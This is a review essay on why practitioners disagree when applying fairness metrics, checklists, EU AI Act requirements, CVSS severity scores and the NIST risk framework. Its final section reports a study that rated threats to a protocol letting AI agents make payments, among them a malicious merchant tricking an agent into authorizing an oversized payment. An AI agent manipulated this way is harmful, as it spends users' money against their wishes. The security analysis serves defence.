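The studies from 2021 and 2022 are out of date on how familiar practitioners are with toolkits. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners consistently had little familiarity with toolkits before 2022, but that studies since 2023 have found practitioners using them in daily work and adapting them. Some companies now have regular procedures for fairness testing. Smith and colleagues (2025), whose study is included in the review, describe fairness specialists in industry who had built dedicated testing pipelines.

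This trend comes mostly from comparing studies that recruited different people, so it is not a measured adoption rate. Of the 62 open-source fairness repositories Mim examined, only 20 were actively maintained.

In 2025 Cinca and colleagues interviewed practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits and found the same confusion that Lee and Singh, and Richardson's group, had found in 2021. According to Deng and colleagues, participants in all of these studies often did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In the hiring example, the choice between these metrics determines whether the model passes or fails. Participants also confused methods applied during training with those applied afterwards.

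Some of the disagreement is about what fairness means, and it begins before anyone opens a toolkit. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from several continents. Ten defined fairness by how a model behaves, for example toward people with different sensitive attributes, and four gave an ethical and operational definition. Participants also mentioned the quality and balance of the data. Someone who defines fairness that way might approve a system after inspecting its training set, without calculating any of the four rates in the table.

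A minority of the 26 confused fairness with accuracy. In the hiring example, the model makes the right decision for 85 of the 100 people in group A and 94 of the 100 in group B. An engineer who confused the two could conclude that the model treats group B better, even though it selects people from group B less than half as often as people from group A.

Fairness is harder to define and measure for a chatbot than for a hiring model that outputs yes or no, because a chatbot can write almost anything and it is often unclear which groups a given answer affects. Deng and colleagues cite several recent studies in which practitioners struggled to define "fair output" for generative models, let alone assess it. Teams that build conversational agents have trouble measuring emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, and they want tools that evaluate a whole dialogue. Standard fairness libraries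 mostly lack such functions because their designers built them for classification.

### Defining the concept before measuring it

One proposed remedy comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They treat fairness as a construct, an abstract idea that people can measure only through something observable, and argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are actually about which idea of fairness the metric should capture. They recommend checking a measure for reliability (repeated measurements give similar results) and validity (it captures the intended idea).

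In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues divide evaluation into steps. A team starts from the broad and often conflicting meanings people attach to a word, writes an explicit definition, builds an instrument (a metric, a set of test prompts or instructions for human raters) and uses it to produce measurements. The researchers argue that evaluators often skip the explicit definition, so nobody can tell whether a disputed result reflects a bad instrument or a different definition.

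In the hiring case, a team might write, "Applicants who could do the job should have the same chance of selection whatever their group." The main measure should then be the true positive rate, not the selection rate. But an employer learns how well the people it hired can do the job and rarely finds out about those it rejected. With data on hired people alone, the team can estimate precision but not the true positive rate. A team that began with the data it had would therefore probably choose precision, and might never notice that it was answering a different question.

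The same steps apply to a rule that a chatbot "shall not stereotype". One team might count insulting statements about ethnic groups. Another might ask the chatbot to write reference letters for men and women with identical records and compare the adjectives. A chatbot could easily pass the first test and fail the second. If the teams had to write down what they meant by stereotyping, they would find out that they disagreed before they spent money on testing, although they would still have to resolve the disagreement.

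There is limited evidence that this approach changes what practitioners do. Balayn and colleagues provide some indirect support. Their participants reflected on their choice of metric once the interviewers asked about specific use cases and what each option meant, and one newcomer credited the conversation more than the toolkit for a change of view. So a prompt to think about meaning can lead people to reconsider a metric, but the study did not test whether different people would then choose the same one. It would take a controlled experiment, which this field mostly lacks, to separate the effect of a written definition from that of a helpful interviewer.

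### When different choices are legitimate

Many researchers would object that practitioners should not all choose the same metric. *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis supervised by Singh, notes that many of the dozens of proposed definitions are "mathematically incompatible and morally irreconcilable". It recommends that teams define fairness for each system by weighing the ethical and practical trade-offs. Practitioners in finance, for instance, must follow legal definitions of discrimination in lending. Those who build recommender systems may care more about exposure, such as whose products or songs users see.

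The hiring example supports this objection. Suppose the same table came from a tax office, with "selected" meaning "investigated for fraud" and "qualified" meaning "guilty". Innocent people in group A would face investigation four times as often as innocent people in group B, so the false positive rate would be an obvious metric to compare. In hiring, a false positive mostly harms the employer, while a false negative denies a qualified person a job. Two teams could therefore reasonably choose different metrics for these two systems.

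The use case does not fully explain how engineers choose metrics. All 30 participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues worked on the same hospital task, yet some weighed each metric and others ran them all. Some participants said that their gender, nationality or culture affected how they perceived harm, and people with different values may reasonably disagree about which error is worse. But if a company's answer depends on which engineer takes the task, nobody with the authority to decide has done so.

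A legitimate choice should come with a reason that says who is affected, which error hurts them and why that error matters more than the others. The choice should change if those facts change, but not because the team switches to another toolkit or sees that a different metric gives a better score. If the choice is arbitrary, the team can explain it only by saying that the metric was the default or that the model passed it.

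After seeing results, a team can pick the metric that makes its model look best and invent good reasons for the choice. Recording the definition, groups, metric and limit beforehand prevents this. The team can then give a second team the definition and a description of the system, but not the metric, and ask what they would measure. If the second team chooses a different metric, the definition is still too vague.

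The engineers may not be the right people to write that definition. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that deciding which biases matter and which metric best captures them depends on the experience of people who know the field. They designed a tool called FairAware with human resources experts and tested it on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, measuring how well participants understood the metrics and how accurately they identified biases. They concluded that people without technical training could use such tools to identify biases, but that the tools should check users' understanding before those users make higher-stakes decisions.

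## Turning checklists and legal text into a team's tasks

A team that has a definition and a metric still has to turn them into tasks. Software teams usually split their work into tickets, entries in a project-management program that each describe one task. To write a useful ticket, the team has to decide what someone will do, who will do it and what will count as finished. The instruction "Monitor the model for unfair outcomes" specifies none of these. One team could turn it into a monthly comparison of men's and women's selection rates, run by a named data scientist. If the gap exceeded five percentage points, the product manager would have a week to decide whether to suspend the model. Another team could turn it into ten minutes on fairness at each quarterly review, and both could report that they had followed the instruction.

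### A checklist without pass marks

Checklists are one attempt to turn principles into tasks. Few early AI ethics checklists involved the people who would have to use them. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to write one for fairness. They held 14 interviews, drafted a checklist and took it to 27 workshops in two rounds. Participants stuck notes beside the items they wanted to change and used colored dots to mark those that would be especially easy or hard for their teams. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

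The first draft of Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist* had an item that read "Define fairness criteria". The matching item in the published version lists what a team should decide when defining them, including how it will assess the criteria at each later stage, who will judge the results, what data it needs and how much deviation is acceptable. A product manager could write several tickets from that, but the item doesn't specify an owner or a figure for acceptable deviation.

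Madaio and colleagues deliberately left numerical thresholds out of their fairness checklist. Some participants had feared that it would contain them, and one said that if an item is about whether a team has met some number, "it becomes easy to game". The researchers therefore used words like "scrutinize" and let each team set its own limits. The fear is reasonable, but a team can also game a limit it sets itself, by choosing one that its model already meets. The researchers meant the items to prompt discussion, and they warn users that completing them will not guarantee fairness.

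Madaio and colleagues also describe how misuse of checklists in aviation led to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots then made their own changes in the cockpit. They skipped or combined items when they thought another check covered the same thing, and so missed critical actions. The researchers who investigated recommended letting airlines customize the lists and having one pilot read out each item while the other confirmed it.

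### Who rewrites the items

The published fairness checklist likewise includes instructions for teams to add, revise or remove items to suit their product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking 13 practitioners from seven organizations to adapt the checklist to their own systems while thinking aloud. Three of the four researchers had helped write the checklist. Only four of the participants had used an AI fairness or ethics checklist before, so much of what the others described was a prediction.

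A data science manager who worked on a healthcare model gave the clearest example of a team changing a checklist. The manager's team would start with an off-the-shelf checklist and make it more demanding by adding concerns specific to its field, such as not sharing information protected by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The team usually discussed the checklist at the start of a project, either during a half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate meeting.

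One participant asked whether a team could skip checklist stages that were not relevant to it. Another wanted to add fairness questions to existing privacy reviews, because colleagues already had "review fatigue". That would give the questions a date and a person responsible for them, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness concerns could be overlooked among privacy concerns. For example, a privacy reviewer can check who sees an applicant's data without asking whether the model treats the applicant fairly.

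Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One was to consider whose power the system would increase and whose it would reduce. A participant who loved this question still expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

Most participants expected product, program or project managers to adapt the checklist, since these managers already handled other compliance work. Participants expected data scientists to advise the managers on which items applied, and far fewer mentioned experts from outside the team. They were much less sure who would decide whether a completed item was good enough, or who could stop a launch. Several wanted someone to approve the work, but most said nobody on their team had the expertise.

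The task can also depend on who is assigned it. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about how they reduce ethical risks. Product managers and others in administrative roles often set guidelines and arranged training. Developers evaluated the model's outputs or compared its performance across populations, while security and privacy staff mainly relied on measures such as encryption and access control. So an instruction to "reduce the risk of harm" might lead to training, model testing or encryption, depending on who receives it. However, the respondents were describing their usual practice, not how they would carry out a common instruction.

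Teams can also go wrong by adapting too little. Madaio and colleagues describe a case from Pushkarna and colleagues in which a team had documented a dataset with a Data Card, a structured summary of a dataset's contents. The team then modified that template for a second dataset it believed was similar, but did not add sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the new dataset. The team could have filled in every section accurately and still left out information readers needed. This single case doesn't show how often templates fail this way.

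### Fourteen requirements at one startup

Unlike a voluntary checklist, the EU AI Act is legally binding. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a startup's attempt to turn parts of the Act into tasks. The startup, which makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers, had about ten people in development and related roles. Its products did not count as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer.

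Jarvers began with the articles most relevant to developers and with Annex IV, which lists what technical documentation must contain. After consulting legal scholars about unclear passages, Jarvers condensed these provisions into 14 requirements under six headings, such as data governance and human oversight. Jarvers set aside provisions aimed mainly at company leaders or outside assessors for separate treatment. The chief technology officer then helped adapt the 14 requirements to the company's work before the developers saw them.

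In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner attended a 90-minute workshop, the most time the leadership would pay for. They split into three groups, and each group took two of the six headings. For each requirement, they wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and how the company might comply. Everyone then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. Afterwards, the researchers turned the ideas into concrete actions, agreed on a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer, and entered actions as tickets in the program the developers used for their other work.

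Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers responded. In the first, convergence, the law required something the team already wanted. For example, the Act requires automatic records of certain events, and the developers wanted such records to trace errors that customers reported. In the second, existing practice already satisfied the requirement. In the third, disconnection, developers saw only paperwork or could not tell what the law required of them. The company did not train its own models, for instance, so the team struggled to find anything to do about data governance.

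The researchers tracked three of the actions for eight weeks:

| Requirement | What the company did | Time | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic records (Article 12) | Installed Langfuse, a program that logs what the AI does at each step | About 32 hours | The logs identified the customer organization but not the individual user |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message, and wrote up the result | About 2 hours | Nothing, in the company's own assessment |
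| Write technical documentation (Article 11) | Drew diagrams of the software at three levels of detail | About 8 hours | Other parts of Annex IV |

The gap in the logs shows a risk when a legal requirement overlaps with an engineering need. To fix a bug, a developer needs to know what the model did and for which customer. For certain high-risk systems, Article 12 also requires a record of the person who verified the result, which does little to help with debugging. The company was not breaking the law, because its products were not high-risk. But a team with a high-risk system could install the same program, find that it solved the debugging problem and close the ticket before the logs met the legal requirement.

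On the chart, the developers rated requirements that helped users or themselves as high-impact, and those they thought mainly served auditors as low-impact. They said the architecture diagrams had "negligible" value beyond compliance. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers may treat such requirements as box-ticking. This is evidence about attitudes more than conduct, since the diagrams were still drawn.

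The evidence also comes from only eight people at one firm, which already held two certificates for managing security and AI. Jarvers designed and led the workshop, had a professional stake in its success, and collected named survey answers from colleagues. As safeguards, an outside researcher helped run the session and took independent notes, Papakyriakopoulos had no connection to the company, and the company reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information.

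None of this shows whether the tasks would satisfy a regulator, and the researchers say workshops like theirs do not guarantee that they would. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after Jarvers had simplified them. Legal interpretation remained specialized work, part of what *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) calls "bridging work". Only one group worked on each heading, so we don't know whether a second group would have come up with the same tasks.

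### Seventeen readers of one regulation

Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, gave the same legal text to 17 students in a graduate course on privacy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Nine were mainly interested in building technology and eight in business or legal compliance. The text was a US regulation that lists what electronic health-record software must do to be certified. The students first had a tutorial on six types of ambiguity, a term the researchers use broadly to include vague and incomplete wording. They then had 50 minutes to mark up 23 paragraphs. They also recorded whether engineers should be able to build compliant software from each one.

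The 17 participants found an average of 33 ambiguities each in 104 lines, but they rarely agreed on which paragraphs were ambiguous. Although all of them marked the same paragraph and 16 marked another, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.04 over the whole text. Kappa for whether engineers could build from a paragraph was 0.005, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

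The students answered yes to that second question 216 times and no 83 times. With that split, they would have matched about 60% of the time by chance, and they did hardly any better. They had also marked an unintentional ambiguity in 104 of the 216 yes cases. So they often noticed a gap and still thought engineers could go ahead, which in practice would mean filling the gap with a guess.

One paragraph requires the software to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". To implement this, an engineer needs a number of minutes and a rule for what counts as activity. The software company, the hospital or the individual user could set the time. Another paragraph gives authorized users access to records "during an emergency", without defining one. Thirteen students thought this gap was intentional. It may well have been, since a fixed list could leave out the emergency a doctor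 faces.

The two groups noticed different problems. The technologists found 1.8 times as many incomplete passages as the others, who found 4.4 times as many words with several meanings. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues' follow-up, *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements*, says more generally that the policy analysts who write rules and the engineers who build to them approach ambiguity differently. A regulator who checks a draft only with other policy staff may therefore miss gaps that would stop an engineer.

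The participants were students with no lawyer or colleague to consult, and professionals with more time might agree more. One student marked 55 ambiguities in the first 11 paragraphs and none in the other 12, so fatigue or lack of time probably lowered the scores. Discussion may not fix the problem, though. Massey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working alone accepted too many legal requirements as ready to build, while groups rejected too many that were adequate.

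### Where the AI Act's standards and deadlines stand

Technical standards are supposed to fill many of the AI Act's gaps. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows an officially recognized ("harmonized") standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission has yet to adopt the sector-specific standards that companies need to put the Act into practice. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the drafting process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The startup's certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is no substitute for harmonized standards because it covers how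 an organization runs its AI work, whereas the Act sets requirements for each system.

The EU has also postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as hiring, will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk duties will follow in August 2028, and Marcelin (2026), in the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, also expects the Act to take full effect that year. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, which was the subject of the startup's two-hour check, was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies with high-risk systems have about another year to prepare, but they don't know what the final standards will require.

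Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is useful. Lawmakers cannot foresee every kind of AI system, so they write general rules, and companies try different ways of meeting them. Regulators can learn from the results, for example in "sandboxes", where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. If officials fixed the details too early, they would lose this chance to learn. The researchers still want legal certainty in the long run. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether regulators do learn. Massey and colleagues make the more familiar point that a loosely worded law, such as one requiring "reasonable" encryption, can outlast one that names a particular algorithm.

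The argument for learning depends on regulators finding out what companies did. If a developer settles a legal question in a ticket that only colleagues can read, the regulator can't learn from that decision. Two companies could settle the same question in opposite ways and both report that they comply.

### Fitting a requirement or weakening it

Much of the rewriting in these studies was clearly necessary. A healthcare team needs items about health data, and a company that trains no models cannot document how it chose its training data. The airlines and the Data Card team made the mistake of adapting too little. An auditor who treated every edit as an evasion would often be wrong.

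But the people who adapt a requirement often have to do the work it creates or answer for the delay. At the startup, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. One participant in the 2020 checklist study said that companies reward product managers in ways that encourage them to look as if they have done the right thing. Practitioners in the 2024 study expected product managers to rewrite the checklist. There is good evidence that teams need to adapt requirements. It is plausible that they also quietly weaken them, but none of the studies compared how demanding the items were before and after the changes.

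The new wording alone may not reveal which of the two has happened. Suppose a hospital raises its automatic log-off time in operating rooms from 10 minutes to 60. It may have done so because surgeons cannot stop to type a password and only authorized staff can enter the room. Or staff may have complained about logging in, and a manager wanted the complaints to stop. The setting would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need a record of each change that includes:

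- the old wording and the new wording, or a note that the team removed the item
- who proposed the change, who approved it, and whether either of them was responsible for the launch date
- the date, and whether the team had already seen test results
- the fact about the product that justifies the change, stated so that someone else can check it
- an example of something that would have failed under the old wording but passes under the new one, or a statement that there is none
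- what would make the team reverse the change

The example of a changed verdict is probably the most useful entry. If a company trains no models, it can delete a question about training data without letting anything pass that would have failed. If it deletes every question about data, problems with its test data could go unnoticed. Changing "record who verified each result" to "record which customer used the system" would let logs pass that should have failed. The team might have a good reason for the change, since Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that tracking individual users could conflict with data privacy. If the team records its reason, a regulator could accept or reject it.

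The fairness checklist encourages teams to document their priorities and trade-offs, but no item covers changes to the checklist itself. The startup's record is better in this respect. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos published a table that links each of the 14 requirements to an article of the Act and to the planned actions, so an outsider can check what the company did with them. The provisions that Jarvers set aside before the workshop are harder to check because the researchers describe them only by type.

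## Rating how serious a risk is

Because teams rarely have time to fix every problem they find, many rules require them to sort problems into levels of severity and treat the worst first. A bank might have days to repair a "critical" software flaw but could leave a "medium" one until the next scheduled update. Frontier AI companies similarly tie safeguards to levels of capability. This works only if different people assign the same problem to the same level. The best evidence on whether they do comes from software security, where practitioners have shared one public scoring system for about two decades.

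### How eight answers become one score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organization that supports security incident teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which most of the research covers, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics:

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker must be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
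| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack exposes data, alters data or disrupts the service | None, low, high |

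A formula turns each choice into a number and combines them. Take a flaw in Google Chrome that let attackers run their own code through a malicious image inside a PDF. FIRST's published answers are a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges but does need a user to open the file, with unchanged scope and high impact on all three counts. The calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

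exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 8.8. FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and scores of 9.0 or more "Critical", so this flaw is High. If the analyst changes just one of the eight answers and decides that the scope is changed, a slightly different formula puts the impact at 6.05 and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The score becomes 9.6, which is Critical.

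### 196 analysts score the same flaws

Analysts disagree about that answer more than almost any other. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. Each participant scored four flaws from short written descriptions. For each flaw on which the researchers studied Scope, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed".

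Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the answers with the variance expected if people chose at random. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement. With two options, the variance is the product of the two shares, so random choice gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a 60/40 split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The coefficient for that split is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. The reported values for Scope ranged from about 0.04 to 0.08.

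The split stayed about the same whether the official answer was "changed" (two of the flaws) or "unchanged" (the other three), so the facts of the case had little effect on what people chose. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Participants also had trouble with User Interaction, although it sounds easier. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves malicious code on a website, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page. FIRST's guidance is that this requires user interaction because the victim has to visit the page, but it can seem not to, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything. Only 58% of participants chose "required", and the coefficient was 0.02. In the reflected version of the attack, the victim has to click on a malicious link, and 76% chose "required".

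Participants also scored a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that, like the one in Chrome, involved a malicious image inside a PDF. The official attack vector is "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat. About 70% of participants gave the official answer for Chrome and 60% for Acrobat. FIRST's explanation of the difference was spread over several documents.

These figures don't show how often analysts disagree about a typical flaw, because Wunder and colleagues asked experienced users which metrics led to arguments and then chose common flaws that would test those metrics. The measured agreement also depends on the statistic. Finn's coefficient is lower when the options people chose are further apart on the list. It was 0.75 for a flaw that let attackers intercept a banking app's traffic, where about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network". It was only 0.33 for the 70/30 split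 on Chrome, because "network" and "local" are further apart.

### Experience, documentation and time

Wunder and colleagues counted how many of each participant's answers matched the official ones. Years of work with CVSS did not predict a higher count, and neither did attending one of FIRST's courses or claiming to know the documentation well. An earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues, with 73 students and professionals, found that accuracy rose with experience, so it isn't settled whether experience improves accuracy.

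Actual knowledge of the documentation did predict accuracy. The researchers asked about seven special cases, such as whether the Availability metric covers the availability of data. It covers only the performance and operation of the service, but 57% of participants said it included data, and 38% answered correctly. People who got more of these cases right also scored the flaws more accurately, as did those who said they consulted the documents while scoring. Part of this link is to be expected, because the answer key came from the same official documents. Around 30% of participants had never read the documentation. All the factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

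Some people decide how serious a weakness is first, then choose values for the eight metrics to match. The survey included two weaknesses that could help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, such as a web server that reveals its version number. FIRST's rules give a score of zero if there is no damage, but fewer than 10% of participants gave either one a zero. One participant admitted "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector" to force a low score, so the calculated score only recorded a judgment the participant had already made.

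Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed level. Of those, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so a general shift toward stricter or more lenient scoring doesn't explain the changes. An organization therefore can't make its scores consistent just by giving all the work to one expert.

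If the other six answers are the official ones, the stored cross-site scripting flaw stays at Medium, with a score between 4.6 and 6.4, however people answer the disputed Scope and User Interaction metrics. But 13 of the 32 people who scored the flaw twice changed its level, so each of them must have departed from the official answers on some other metric in at least one round. One such departure can be enough for the disputed answers to change the level. For example, if the effect on availability is rated "low" instead of "none", changing only Scope and User Interaction can move the score from 5.5 (Medium) to 7.4 (High).

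### Disagreement in published scores

Conditions for scoring are better at work than in a survey. Participants said that an average of ten people take part in an assessment at their workplaces, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. But the scores that organizations publish also differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the bodies that register flaws, often the software's own makers, with those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored by January 2025, 26,931 (61%) had different scores. NVD analysts sometimes accept an outside score without adding their own. If all flaws with only an outside score are counted as agreement, the share with different scores falls to about 37%.

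Some of these differences are not mistakes. A company that distributes Linux may switch on a protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit, so its lower score is right for its own product. Often the two sides know different things. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, rated one flaw's effect on confidentiality as low. The NVD rated it high and gave the reason "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed", but HackerOne may have known of a limit that it didn't write down.

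Better descriptions may be reducing the disagreement. If unchallenged scores count as agreement, 48% of the registering bodies differed from the NVD by a median of at least one metric before 2025. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% did, and the share of very short descriptions (up to ten words) fell from over 20% to 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from longer descriptions, because nobody assigned description length at random.

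The NVD also publishes how often each outside scorer's answers match its own. HackerOne had matched on 140 of 176 metrics, or 79.5%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026). NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ENISA as of 04/08/2026* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had matched on 45 of 48, or 93.8%. A scorer needs 95% to reach the top category. This system gives scorers a reason to follow the guidance, but it measures agreement with one agency, which may itself lack information.

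### Version 4.0 drops Scope

FIRST has replaced the metrics that caused the most trouble. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to any "subsequent system" separately, instead of rating Scope. User Interaction now has three values: none, passive and active. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary involvement, which fits someone who visits an infected page. FIRST also split Attack Complexity into two metrics.

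Whether analysts agree more under version 4.0 is still unknown. Wunder's laboratory recruited analysts for a new study through FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but the laboratory's project page, *Consistency of CVSS*, gives results only for version 3.1. At least some of the old confusion remains. In a forum post titled *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer of the wiki software XWiki described having "a hard time understanding" how to fill in the replacement for Scope, again for cross-site scripting.

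The boundaries between levels are also a matter of judgment. To set them for CVSS 4.0, FIRST asked the more than 30 members of its CVSS committee to mark where Medium, High and Critical should begin. Five responded, and FIRST averaged their choices.

### Written rules for vehicle hazards

Car makers face a similar problem under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where they could happen, and how well the driver could control it. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into a lower category that needs no special measures. For a potentially fatal failure in an everyday driving situation, the level is D if drivers could hardly control it and C if they normally could. Control is especially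 hard to rate for an automated vehicle, because the driver may not be watching the road.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) of automated automotive systems*, tried to replace some of this judgment with rules. They broke the ratings into parameters and wrote rules for deriving a rating from them. In a workshop, they gave their rules for severity and controllability to functional safety experts from several countries, and revised the rules based on the results. Variation between the experts decreased but did not disappear. The results were qualitative, so they indicate the direction of the effect more than its size. Khastgir and colleagues warn that the rules have to be comprehensive to be reliable, because experts have to fall back on their own judgment in situations the rules don't cover.

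This fits the findings on CVSS, where 42% of the analysts didn't follow FIRST's existing rule for stored cross-site scripting. A rule helps only if it covers the case and the rater knows about it.

### Words for probability

Many risk ratings combine severity with likelihood, and people often express likelihood in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried to standardize these words. In its reports, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

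Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as intended. They gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Readers' answers varied considerably and were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Their interpretations also correlated with their views on climate change. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers alongside the word. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in a study in 24 countries.

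The participants were members of the public, and specialists who use a scale every day may do better. But the same thing could easily happen when an AI company's safety team writes to its executives. Suppose the team reports that serious misuse is "unlikely", meaning a 5% chance, and an executive reads the word as 30%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of six, and neither side would know it. If the team writes "unlikely (about 5%)", the executive can see the estimate and dispute it.

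### What the NIST framework leaves open

The best-known general framework for AI risk in the United States has no common scale for severity or likelihood. This is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that also runs the NVD. Under its four parts, organizations are to "govern" AI risk by setting policies and responsibilities, "map" the context and possible harms of each system, "measure" the risks, and "manage" them by deciding what to do. This work includes estimating the likelihood and size of each possible impact, documenting how much risk the organization will tolerate, and determining whether development or deployment should go ahead.

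NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organization sets its own, and it has no formula like the one in CVSS. Two employers could follow the framework faithfully and find that the same hiring model selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men, yet one could rate the risk "medium" and the other "high", and only one might withdraw the model. NIST does advise organizations to stop development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when "catastrophic risks are present", but it sets no measurable point at which a risk becomes catastrophic. A companion document from 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI and more than 200 suggested actions, and it also leaves the tolerance to the organization.

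This makes sense because NIST wrote one framework for every industry, and an error rate that is tolerable in a music recommender would be unacceptable in a medical device. But "high risk" at one organization may mean something quite different at another.

Few studies examine how organizations use the NIST framework. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) judged companies' implementation of the practices the framework recommends "sporadic and selective at best", and proposed a questionnaire for scoring an organization's progress. The complaint that guidance is too abstract, common in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, is about responsible AI guidance in general, not NIST's. No published study appears to have asked several people to rate the risk of the same AI system under the NIST framework and counted how often their ratings matched.

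### A test on threats to AI agents

Researchers have measured agreement on a narrower kind of AI risk. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) is a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments on a user's behalf. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats to the protocol, such as a malicious merchant tricking an agent into authorizing too large a payment. For each threat, they filled in the 11 base metrics of CVSS 4.0 and ten further factors designed for AI agents, and the researchers then calculated the severity level.

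Pairs of raters reached the same level 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.80 in a version that gives partial credit for neighboring levels. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few threats (95% interval 0.52 to 0.98). Agreement was much higher than the survey of 196 analysts found on Scope, but Scope is a single metric, while a level combines several. Raters can disagree on several metrics and still reach the same level, as the scores for stored cross-site scripting illustrate.

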